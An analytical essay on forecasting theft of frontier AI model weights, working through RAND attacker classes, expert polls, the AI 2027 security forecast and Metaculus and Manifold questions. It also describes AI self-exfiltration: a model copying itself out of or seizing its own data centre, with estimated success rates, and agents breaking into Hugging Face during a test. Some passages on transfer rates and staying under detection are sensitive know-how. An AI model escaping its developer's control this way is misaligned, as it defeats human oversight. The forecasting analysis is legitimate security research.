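# Estimating the probability that frontier AI model weights will be stolen

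## Defining the theft whose probability is wanted

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for calculating with them. Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over enormous quantities of text, until the calculation gives useful answers. Almost everything the finished model can do comes from its final weights. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, mostly keep their weights secret. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic send in questions and get back answers, while the weights stay on servers that the company controls. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which is called open-weight release.

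Exfiltration means copying weights out of the systems where their developer intends to keep them. Security researchers, survey panels and forecasting sites have estimated the probability that someone will do this to a frontier developer. An estimate means little unless the reader knows which theft it covers, because "the weights will be stolen" could describe many different thefts.

### The files and why nobody can call them back

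*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would target the weights before anything else. Producing them requires chips, training data and the developer's own improvements to the method, all of which are expensive. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of text averaging about three-quarters of a word). Someone who stole the weights would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model.

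Frontier developers rarely disclose how large their weight files are. RAND relied on an outside estimate that GPT-4's take up terabytes (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes). A very large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in July 2026 provides a better reference point. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the files, the model has 2.8 trillion weights stored at about four bits each. Hyperstack, a cloud company, calculated that this implies roughly 1.4 terabytes before overhead, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the actual download is 1.56 terabytes.

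Copying 1.56 terabytes of weights over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. A thief who held the transfer to a hundredth of that rate to avoid detection would need two weeks. RAND counts the size as an advantage for the defender, since a large transfer is easier to spot or block. The size helps less against someone standing next to the server, because the weights would fit on a portable drive.

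A thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and nothing it later does to its own files affects the copy. The developer's other safeguards also stop working, as Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Companies monitor what customers ask for, but they can't monitor a thief who runs the model on its own machines. Companies also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove the refusals with a little further training.

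Once a copy is public, finding the thief would not contain it. Willison counted seven companies already selling access to Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. RAND concludes that guarding particular copies of a published model has no value. Legal action could still limit some uses. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so there is someone to send a takedown request to. Such requests would have some effect on a company renting out a leaked model, but none on a government running one in its own building.

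### What a thief still needs

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues wrote in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that a frontier model's weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", though "immediate" is a little strong.

Running Kimi K3 first requires enough chips to hold all 2.8 trillion of its weights in memory. The model uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, but the selection changes from token to token. A user of Hugging Face, the site where developers publish models, ran it on sixteen Nvidia H200 chips in two machines. The weights took up about 103 of the 141 gigabytes on each chip, and the user considered sixteen the minimum for that type. The system produced about 17 tokens a second for one person at a time and about 147 in total for 54 simultaneous requests. The cloud company Lambda, using sixteen newer B200 chips, reached 298 tokens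 a second across 32 requests. That rate would produce nearly 26 million tokens a day, or some 19 million words, which is ample for a laboratory or an intelligence service but far too little for a public chatbot with millions of users. Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service.

Serving software, the programs that load a model across many chips and feed requests to it, is free. Two widely used packages, vLLM and SGLang, supported Kimi K3 on the day of its release, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). But LMSYS, which speaks for SGLang's developers, also wrote that the new design departs from convention almost everywhere that serving software makes assumptions, and Moonshot and Nvidia helped it adapt. When the Hugging Face user tried both packages, vLLM loaded so much onto each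 chip that no usable room remained, and SGLang worked only after two repairs to the network and file settings. So a thief also needs engineering skill, though the user's account seems to describe the work of one competent person.

Running a stolen model would be harder than running Kimi K3, because Moonshot published documentation and helped outsiders adapt their software. The thief of a secret model may have to reconstruct its architecture, which specifies how the weights combine. RAND thought the structure of the weights might reveal the architecture, but Nevo was more cautious and said it can't always be fully inferred. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post on thieves' motives, guesses that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the company's other secrets too, which would mostly solve this problem. Nevo called all these needs "fairly small potatoes"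 beside the cost of producing the weights. That seems right for a state or a well-funded company, but the chips alone would be an obstacle for a lone hobbyist.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND's scale for the resources behind an attack has five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a given number of people with given skills, time and money. The scale has stayed in use, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted it unchanged in 2026.

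| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; abler hackers attacking at random |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers; capable groups on a low-priority job |
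| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has far less money and significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
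| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

The classes describe individual operations, so the same intelligence agency can fall into different classes if it runs a cheap, opportunistic attack on one company and spends years on another. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Each budget covers a single operation, so a state that already has a store of unpublished software flaws can do much more with $10 million than a newcomer that has to find or buy them.

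OC3 is an awkward class for estimating probabilities because "the chance of an OC3 theft" combines two largely unrelated risks, theft by a ten-person criminal gang and theft by one senior researcher who has a valid login but no budget. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment, even though the measures only partly overlap, and that is a sensible way for a security team to group them.

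Security levels, SL1 to SL5, mirror the classes: each describes a system meant to withstand the attackers of the same number. The wording weakens on the way up. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, and one at SL3 "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates or insiders. At SL2 and SL4 the promise is to stop "most" operations of the matching class. SL5 is a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations, which is about as far from a guarantee as a definition can get. RAND attached a benchmark set of measures to each level. At SL2, for instance, weights live only on servers and never on laptops, and SL3 brings in interfaces through which staff can use a model without being able to copy it. A company at SL3 has protection designed for criminals and disgruntled staff. It might still stop a state, but the level gives no reason to expect so. (RAND's experts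 also judged how feasible each method of attack is for each class, which is a separate exercise from these definitions.)

### What an estimate has to specify

To be usable, an estimate of the probability of theft must specify the actor, the developers it covers, the model, the end date, whether it concerns private theft or a public leak, and whether the theft must become known to count.

Actors differ in their motives as much as in their capabilities. Banerjee's list of motives includes removing the safeguards for misuse, selling the weights to other governments, speeding up one's own AI research, and publishing the model out of conviction. It also includes the model copying itself to machines outside its developer's control, with no human thief. An estimate for "any actor" covers all of these cases, while an estimate for one named state covers only a small part of them. A reader who confuses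 the two kinds of estimate will think that two forecasters disagree when they do not.

The probability of at least one theft rises quickly with the number of developers counted. Suppose that five companies each had a 5% risk of theft in a year, and that the risks were independent. The chance that none lost its weights would be 0.95^5, or 77%, so the chance that at least one did would be 23%, more than four times the risk of any single company. Real risks are not independent, since one attacker or one shared supplier can hit several firms, but adding companies still raises the total risk. The list of companies also needs a date, because a firm at the frontier today may not be there in four years.

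The probability also depends on which models count. If any model from a frontier developer counts, the definition includes old models and forgotten copies in poorly secured storage, which RAND lists among the routes of attack. If only the newest models count, the target is much smaller and more closely watched. Either choice can be reasonable. Banerjee considers an unreleased model the most valuable if it speeds up AI research. Nevo said that a stolen model may lose its value for competition between countries once better ones appear, but that a model able to help someone do something terrible stays dangerous whatever its developer releases later.

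Forecasters usually give an end date, but they less often say whether past thefts count. If a state copied a company's weights last year and the theft is still undetected, a forecast of theft "by the end of 2030" may or may not include it.

Private theft means that the thief keeps the weights to itself, while a public leak means that an unauthorised copy becomes available for anyone to download. A thief who sells the weights to one other government has not caused a leak. States have reasons to prefer secrecy. Banerjee points out that public knowledge of the theft would damage a state's diplomatic relations, and that a developer could identify its own model in public, for instance with a secret phrase it had trained the model to recognise. Activists, by contrast, want to publish the weights. The estimated split between private thefts and public leaks therefore depends largely on the mix of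 actors in the estimate.

What evidence counts depends on whether the definition requires the theft to become known. Whoever resolves a forecasting question can only rely on reports, so they will mark a theft that stays secret as "no". A security expert asked the same question may well be counting secret thefts too.

An estimate that specifies all six might give the probability that an OC4 or OC5 operation copies the complete weights of the newest model of at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind between January 2027 and December 2028 and keeps them private, whether or not anyone discovers the theft. Two people who give different probabilities for that event disagree about how likely it is, rather than about which event they mean.

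Copying a model's behaviour is a different event from stealing its weights. In distillation, somebody sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The developer's weights are not taken, and the new model resembles the original only as far as the answers reveal it. Model extraction is closer to theft because it tries to work out some or all of the actual weights from the model's responses. RAND included both among its 38 routes of attack because its scope covered "mimicry" of weights as well as theft, so an estimate built on RAND's list may include them implicitly. Stealing a company's training methods is also a different event. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, a stolen training recipe is valuable only to somebody with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out.

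### Turning a total into a yearly risk

Nobody can compare a 40% chance by 2030 with a 10% chance next year until both cover the same span. The usual way is to turn each into an annual probability, h: the chance that the theft happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year without a theft is 1 − h. The chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times, and the cumulative probability P is what remains:

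P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If the annual probability of theft h is constant, and P is the probability of theft over T years, then h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). For a 50% chance over five years, the fifth root of 0.5 is 0.871, so h is about 13%. Dividing 50% by five gives 10%, which is too low, because a 10% annual chance produces only a 41% chance over five years. The error from dividing is small when P is small and grows as P rises. An 80% chance over five years corresponds to 27.5% a year, but division gives 16%.

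| Cumulative probability | Per year, over 3 years | Per year, over 5 years | Per year, over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 9.1% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 20.6% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 41.5% | 27.5% | 14.9% |

Nevo used the same arithmetic with people in place of years. In his example, the head of a company is 98% sure that each of the fifty employees who can read the weights is trustworthy. The chance that all fifty are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36% (he said 37%), which leaves about a 64% chance of a leak. Nevo assumed the 98% figure rather than measuring it.

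The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, and there is little reason to think this is true of AI weights. Models grow more valuable, attackers acquire better tools, and companies tighten their security at their own pace. Yearly risks of 4%, 7%, 12%, 17% and 24% also combine to about 50% over five years. Converting that forecast to 13% a year would give the right total but make the first year's risk about three times too high. When a forecaster gives probabilities for several dates, it is better to calculate the risk for each interval separately.

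Uncertainty about the annual rate causes a less obvious error. Suppose an estimator thinks a company's security is equally likely to be good, with a 2% risk of theft each year, or poor, with a 25% risk. Next year's risk is the average, 13.5%. Putting that into the formula gives 52% over five years, but averaging the two five-year totals gives 43%. The formula's figure is too high because it applies 13.5% every year, when each year without a theft makes good security more likely and so lowers the estimate for the next year. Outsiders know very little about how well these companies guard their weights, so their estimates usually involve this uncertainty, and the conversion is best treated as rough.

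Whether anyone will steal a frontier developer's weights by the end of 2030 is a different question from whether such weights will leak by then. Theft covers any company, any model and any thief, including an intelligence service that copies the files and never discloses it. A leak requires an unauthorised copy that anybody can download, which a state thief has good reason to avoid and the world would probably notice. Someone could reasonably consider a theft more likely than not and a leak unlikely.

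If dangerous users would get a model's weights through theft anyway, publishing them openly adds less harm than it first appears to, and the case for secrecy weakens. How much it weakens depends on whether the thief is likely to keep the weights private or release them openly, because a private theft gives the model to one more party while an open release gives it to everyone.

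## Reading expert judgments

Two small polls at FAR.Labs, a workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, California, are the most direct record of what security specialists think about weight theft. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives the raw results of both. It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company races a Chinese rival to build ever more capable AI. Dean used the polls to help decide what should happen in the scenario.

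The first poll took place on 16 November 2024, during a scenario-planning session at a workshop on AI security. Thirty people took part and 27 answered, choosing agree, neutral or disagree for each of three statements. The statement on theft was that a state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights from a US company before 2030".

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
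| A state will most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030 | 21 (78%) | 4 (15%) | 2 (7%) |
| No company will bring its weights to SL5 unless the law pushes it and the US government helps | 17 (63%) | 5 (19%) | 5 (19%) |
| If the government made AI security its top defence priority, with over $100 billion, a whole frontier project could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 (22%) | 6 (22%) | 15 (56%) |

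SL5 is the security level meant to withstand top-priority state operations. Most participants doubted that a company would reach it alone, and most doubted that even a very well-funded government programme could do so quickly. These doubts help to explain their answer on theft, which Dean described as a "strong consensus".

### Why 78% agreement is not a 78% chance

In the November poll, 27 people each accepted or rejected a statement, and 78% accepted it. None of them gave a probability. If all 27 had put the chance of theft at 55%, they could all have accepted the statement, and the result would have been 100%.

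The words "most likely" also make the poll harder to interpret, because some people use them for anything above 50% and others only for something close to certain. Suppose the two people who disagreed thought the chance was 20%, and the four neutrals thought it was 50%. The average across all 27 would be 56% if the 21 who agreed had 60% in mind, and 83% if they had 95% in mind. Over the five years and six weeks that the statement covers, those averages correspond to annual probabilities of about 15% and 29%, and the poll results are consistent with both.

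The result does imply that the median participant thought theft more likely than not, provided that everyone who agreed meant at least that much. That rules out a group in which most people thought theft was possible but improbable.

Mistaking a percentage of respondents for a probability can produce a large error. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) asked US national security practitioners how likely it is that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Of those who answered, 87% put the probability at 10% or higher, but the median answer was 33%. Quoting 87% as the probability would therefore overstate the median estimate by 54 percentage points. Professionals also make mistakes over how questions are framed. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel of AI experts, thanked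 the institute for revising its report after an error over a "metaprediction" question, which asks people to forecast others' answers.

The November statement also leaves open several details that an estimate has to specify. Theft by any state from any US company with a frontier model would count. It is unclear whether stealing an older model would count, or whether anyone has to discover the theft.

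### Who was in the room

Dean polled people at an AI security workshop on Saturday, 16 November 2024. People who consider weight theft a remote worry had little reason to attend, and this self-selection probably raised the share who agreed. It may also have made the answers better informed, because people who attend such workshops are more likely to know how AI companies store their weights. Dean describes the respondents as security professionals but doesn't break down their jobs, so readers can't tell how many had inside experience of a frontier developer.

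Tkeshelashvili and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem. They recruited through their professional networks and participants' suggestions, sent 350 invitations and got 111 completed surveys. They warn that their sample may overrepresent people who already see AI as an important policy issue. Thirty people who attend a workshop because of its topic must be a more skewed sample.

The small sample also matters, though less than who attended. If the 27 had been a random sample of a larger profession, the share of that profession who agreed would probably be between 59% and 89%. The three people who didn't answer could have moved the result to between 70% and 80%. But those ranges assume that everyone decided independently, and these people had been working through scenarios in the same session. If a persuasive speaker had just described how a state would steal the weights, the 21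 agreements might reflect only a few independent opinions.

I would treat the November result, which is nearly two years old, as something like one well-informed and rather worried opinion. It puts the chance that a state will steal frontier model weights by the end of 2029 at more likely than not.

### Ten forecasters in January 2025

The second poll, on 23 January 2025, collected numerical estimates. Dean records that ten people took part, in a forecasting session over Zoom. Some of their answers depend on how long a hacking problem an AI can handle, which he measures by the time a top team of five people would need to solve it.

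| Question (shortened) | Answer |
|---|---|
| If a state steals frontier weights from the US in 2027, the US government finds out in under a month | 46.9% |
| The Stargate data centre, or one of similar size, meets SL5 before 2028 | 41.5% |
| If the US government learns that China stole an AI with a perfect score on Cybench, a hacking test, it urgently raises security to SL5 within six months | 32.8% |
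| A US government project of 200 top researchers, chosen to avoid this, contains at least one foreign spy or coerced person | 51.0% |
| The same for a Chinese government project | 31.7% |
| Problem length at which US AI gains an extra month's lead within three months by sabotage, if Chinese AI handles one-day problems | 23.2 days |
| Problem length at which an AI in an SL4 data centre can take control of its own server | 271.1 days |
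| Problem length at which that AI can copy itself out of the data centre | 303.4 days |

None of these estimates is the probability of a theft. The 46.9% is conditional on a theft having already happened, and the 41.5% concerns the quality of a defence. A site without SL5 might never lose its weights, because no capable state tries to steal them or because the attempt fails.

Dean doesn't specify whether the figures are means or medians, but they are almost certainly means. If people answer in whole percentages, the median of ten answers ends in .0 or .5, and 46.9 does not. One participant moving from 20% to 90% would shift a mean of ten answers by seven points. If the individual answers varied by a typical 25 points, chance alone would leave an uncertainty of about 18 points either way, so the 46.9% figure supports nothing more precise than "a bit under half".

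The spy question is the most useful for estimating theft because its answers can be converted into a rate per person. If each of 200 researchers is equally and independently likely to be compromised, a 51% chance that at least one is compromised implies a chance of about 0.36% for each. The Chinese figure implies about 0.19%. These rates apply to people whom a government has chosen with the risk of spies in mind, so an ordinary company's staff should be riskier. However, a spy who can read research notes may have no way to copy a file of several terabytes.

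### The AI 2027 security forecast

In his own forecast, from April 2025, Dean first tightens RAND's definitions of its security levels. For example, a company reaches his weights security level 4 when it has a 95% chance of defeating an OC4 attempt to steal its frontier weights in under two months, whereas RAND requires only that it stop "most" OC4 attempts. Dean's version is easier to calculate with, but it covers one attempt at a time, so the total risk grows with each further attempt. It also excludes an operation that takes three months.

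He then estimated how large the weight files would be, how fast a thief would have to move them, and how well each company would defend them. The table adds a row to his figures for the transfer rate that his two-month limit would require.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weight file (terabytes) | 1 or 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
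| Dean's transfer rate (terabytes a month) | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Rate needed to finish in two months | 0.5 or 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| OpenBrain's weights security level | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| DeepCent's weights security level | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 |
| OpenBrain staff with privileged access | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of whom compromised | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
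| DeepCent staff with privileged access | 200 | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of whom compromised | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dean expects weight files to grow with the models until early 2027, then shrink as AI-driven research makes smaller models just as capable. OpenBrain starts at about security level 2, mainly because some 1,000 employees work with the weights every day, any of whom could steal them. It reaches level 3 in 2026 by restricting the fast internet connections out of its data centres. Dean assumes that getting from level 3 to level 5 takes about twelve months, even with heavy government help.

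Five terabytes a month is only about 15 megabits a second, the speed of a modest home connection. A large data centre's ordinary outbound traffic is far greater, so the defence depends on noticing or blocking a small, steady leak.

Dean's tables are inconsistent with each other and with his definition. The December 2024 file is one terabyte in the first version and two in the second, with the same transfer rate in both. The rates for December 2025 and December 2026 are too low for a two-month theft. At one terabyte a month, a four-terabyte file takes four months, and at 2.5 terabytes a month, an eight-terabyte file takes more than three. Both columns make the thief's job look easier than the definition does, and the December 2026 column comes just before the theft in the scenario. Dean gives no formula linking the rates to the security levels, so it is hard to tell whether correcting the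 rates would change anything else.

After the forecast came out, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that DeepCent reaches level 3 in late 2026 in the tables but in early 2027 in the story. Dean agreed that the later date was more consistent, but he called the gap minor and left the figures unchanged.

Dean began by assuming that 0.5% of OpenBrain's privileged employees were spies, or five in 1,000, which he considers roughly consistent with the share among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. His estimate peaks at 1% in 2026, as foreign governments take more interest, and falls to zero by the end of 2027, as the company cuts access and watches its remaining staff. A single wartime weapons programme is weak evidence for a rate. In a group of 200 people, a 0.5% rate gives a 63% chance of at least one spy, and a 1% rate gives 87%. Both are higher than the 51%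 from the January poll, but that poll concerned people selected to keep spies out.

Dean defines privileged access by what an employee knows about the company's recent research secrets. The figure of five compromised people in December 2024 therefore refers to people leaking ideas. The number of compromised people who could copy the weights may be smaller, or it may be larger, since a system administrator may have access to the files while knowing little about the research.

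In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, in early 2027. By Dean's figures, the company's security is then between levels 3 and 4 and China is capable of OC5 operations, so under his assumptions China would probably succeed if it tried hard. As of October 2026, the date of the predicted theft is still a few months away.

### Why the theft in the scenario has no probability

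Dean attaches no probability to the theft of Agent-2. A scenario has to pick one course of events, which can hide how uncertain those events are, as his use of the January poll shows. Participants put the chance that the US government would learn of a theft within a month at 46.9%, and in the scenario it does. They put the chance that a Stargate-size cluster would reach SL5 before 2028 at 41.5%, and OpenBrain reaches it at the end of 2027. They put the chance of a spy among 200 vetted Americans at about even, and in the scenario one stays in place until August 2027.

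Dean raised the first two figures because AI advances quickly in his scenario and the government gets involved early, which should make both detection and strong security likelier than the participants assumed. But if the three events were independent and the poll's numbers were right, the chance of all three would be only about one in ten. Almost any detailed story would be similarly improbable, however sensible each step. That doesn't make theft unlikely, since a theft could happen in many ways the scenario leaves out.

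Dean did give percentages for a different route out of the data centre, in which the AI copies itself. For OpenBrain's best model, the chance of success stays below 1% through December 2026, then rises to 1% in April 2027, 4% in August and 30% in December. He started from the poll's estimate that an AI would need to handle hacking problems that take roughly a year, then lowered the results to allow for better security. For DeepCent's model in December 2027, this lowered the chance from 50% to 10%. These figures are the chances that an escape attempt would succeed, and don't measure how likely a model is to try.

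### Whether a thief would come back

In the scenario, China steals OpenBrain's weights once, taking Agent-2. The company then closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, and its next model is so large, about ten terabytes, that stealing it would take more than three months.

A reviewer who had commented on the scenario before its release later argued in an online discussion that China would probably have stolen the weights again, taking Agent-3 or Agent-4. He had become less confident in limits on outgoing traffic because developers were moving towards smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful answers. His other reason was that thieves might be able to compress what they take much further than the scenario assumed, for instance by distilling it. He also thought China would have stolen the results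 of the later training stage, even if it didn't get the whole file. He still considered a single theft plausible, but less likely.

One of the scenario's writers said that the choice between one theft and more had been a toss-up. They settled on one because OpenBrain and the US government could greatly slow a second attempt without giving up much, and because China was only two or three months behind by then and had less to gain.

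Compression seems the stronger point. Dean's file sizes assume one byte per weight, but Moonshot AI stores Kimi K3 at about half that, which would halve the time a thief needs at any given transfer rate. Whether a state would bother with a second theft depends more on how fast the first stolen model goes out of date. The disagreement doesn't affect the estimated probability of at least one theft, but it matters for estimating how many models a thief will hold, or whether a developer that has lost one model can protect the next.

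### Larger surveys

Larger expert panels have estimated the risks of AI, but their published headline figures mostly concern harm rather than theft. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for the years 2025 to 2030. The experts saw about a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. Readers can't derive a probability of theft from that figure, because the AI could be stolen, openly released or still in its developer's hands.

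The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, for the Institute for Security and Technology, comes closer to the subject, since 87% of its respondents have worked for the US government. Its main findings don't include a probability of weight theft. The closest item is the much broader category "cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems", which 39% ranked among the top three threats from AI to national security. When respondents rated particular cyber risks, 52% called AI-assisted discovery of software flaws critical, but that question is about attackers using AI rather than stealing it.

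The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts and forecasters with strong records for probabilities. The highlights of its ninth wave, in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), include no question about weight theft. An earlier wave covered security and geopolitics, so its question list is the first place to look for one.

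LEAP's method would suit questions about weight theft well. In its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute defined a major harm event as one driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050. Assuming it does happen, the panel estimated a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. A theft question in the same form would define the event and give estimates of its probability and timing, none of which the November poll provided.

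The institute also asked some questions under two scenarios, slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. A forecast of weight theft would probably also depend on the pace of AI progress, though the direction is less obvious. Faster progress would give attackers better tools and a more valuable target, but also give developers and governments more reason to spend on security.

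## Reading forecasting-platform questions

Forecasting websites give more exact numbers than a show of hands at a workshop. Each question has a fixed wording and an end date, and someone eventually rules the answer yes or no. On Metaculus, participants enter probabilities, and the site publishes their time-weighted median, called the Community Prediction. On Manifold, traders buy "yes" or "no" shares. A price of 41% means that a yes share costs 41 mana (Ṁ41) and pays Ṁ100 if the event happens. Mana is play money, as The Information notes.

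Both sites have carried questions on weight theft. Few people have answered them, and the wordings describe quite different events.

### Stolen or leaked before 2030

The broadest question, on Metaculus, is whether the weights of "any AI system" from a frontier lab will be "stolen or leaked" before 2030. On 28 December 2024 it had six forecasters, and its page showed 65% for "Your forecast of Crowd Median" and 57% for "Your forecast". Both figures appeared in the form where visitors enter a prediction, so neither is safe to quote as the community's forecast.

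An October 2025 listing of Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of eleven questions, suggests an explanation. It has the same two labels, with 68% for "Your forecast" and 65% for the crowd median, from seven forecasters. Other multi-part questions in the collection show the community's figure beside each part. For example, one about a US–China treaty on AI has 16% beside 2030 and 25% beside 2035. The two labels are therefore probably the names of two sub-questions, one for each participant's own probability and one for a guess at the group's median. If so, the forecasters' own median was 57% in December 2024 and 68% in October 2025.

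The 11-point rise from 57% to 68% may not reflect any news, since the group had grown by only one person. With six or seven forecasts, the median can move that far because one newcomer is more worried than the others or one early participant revises a forecast. Spread over the time remaining at each date, the two figures are about 16% and 24% a year. For comparison, in June 2026 Metaculus had 59 forecasters on whether the United States would pass a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030, and that forecast stood at 85%.

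"Any AI system" in the title includes old models and products other than chatbots, such as AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. "Stolen or leaked" includes both private thefts and public leaks. Two forecasters might both answer 60%, one expecting theft by foreign intelligence services and the other expecting a leak by careless researchers, and the median would not show that they disagree about the cause.

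A second question, Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated ...*, could have separated minor thefts from serious ones, but there is no forecast to use. Metaculus displayed only "Forecast data is empty". FLOPs are the arithmetic operations used in training, a rough measure of a model's size and cost. The question's thresholds are 10e26 before 2026, 10e28 before 2028, 10e30 before 2032, and 10e32 before both 2036 and 2040. In standard computer notation 10e26 means 10 × 10^26, or 10^27, but the question's writer may well have meant 10^26. Forecasters who read the notation differently would be considering thresholds ten times apart.

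### Announced, confirmed or attributed

The answer to other questions depends on what somebody says in public. Manifold asks whether a major AI lab will announce before 2027 that one of its models had its weights "compromised in a cyberattack". The question stood at 41% in May 2026, with 36 traders. It resolves yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack that took place after the market opened and believes that the attackers stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. The title is broader than the rules, because an intruder who altered a model's weights without copying them would have "compromised" them but not stolen them.

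A newer question concerns a single incident in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Metaculus asks whether anyone will confirm before 2027 that this "swarm" took weights belonging to OpenAI. The forecast stood at 7% on 9 September 2026, with 14 forecasters. Turning 7% into an annual probability would make no sense, because the agents either took weights in July or they didn't. The figure combines the chance that they did with the chance that, if so, it will be confirmed by the end of the year. Forecasters who give 7% must therefore put the chance that the agents took weights at 7% or higher.

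The most detailed rules belong to Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a ...*, which ends "frontier AI developer before 2030". In December 2025 it stood at 50%, with three traders. Its conditions are:

- The thief is a sophisticated Russian group, or an insider working for Russian interests.
- The victim has annual revenue above $500 million, and used more than 10^26 operations to train the stolen model. The question's writer expects OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to qualify, and Chinese companies could too.
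- The thief takes the complete weights, or a copy saved when training was at least 70% complete.
- A public source names Russian actors specifically. A government's word is enough. A statement from the victim or a report from a major security firm needs a major news outlet to back it up, and a newspaper's own investigation needs on-the-record statements.

Earlier thefts count if the attribution comes in time, and a denial by the victim weighs heavily against a yes.

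Despite these careful rules, the 50% forecast for the Russian question looks too high. Nearly everything that would satisfy the rules would also count as "stolen or leaked before 2030". If that broader event has a 68% chance, then a 50% chance for the Russian one means that in about three out of four futures with a theft or leak, somebody publicly and specifically blames Russia for one. That is hard to believe when China is also a likely thief.

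The table shows how the three questions with wide coverage would resolve for some hypothetical incidents, all occurring before the relevant deadline. The answers are based on the questions' wording, and a resolver might disagree on the doubtful ones.

| Incident | Any lab, stolen or leaked | Four labs, announced | Russia, attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese agency copies Anthropic's newest weights and nobody finds out | No | No | No |
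| An OpenAI employee copies weights using a valid login and posts them online, and OpenAI confirms it | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Russian military hackers take xAI's best model, and the US government names them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind says that unknown hackers stole an old secret model | Yes | Yes | No |
| A scientist with permission to use AlphaFold 3 uploads its weights for everyone | Probably | No | No |

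RAND puts insiders in the same attacker class as criminal gangs, but an employee who steals weights by copying files they are allowed to open may not have committed a "cyberattack". If insiders are the main danger, the four-lab question will probably miss much of the risk. It also excludes thefts from any company not on its list. When a question requires an announcement, its probability depends on companies' willingness to disclose thefts as well as on their security.

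### Leaks of models that some outsiders already had

In May 2022, Meta announced OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, and offered the full model only to researchers who applied. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) opened on 5 May with the added condition "via a leak or hack by 2023". The 57 forecasters had a median of 1% and a mean of 3.4%, so at least a few must have answered well above 1%. The question resolved no on 1 January 2023.

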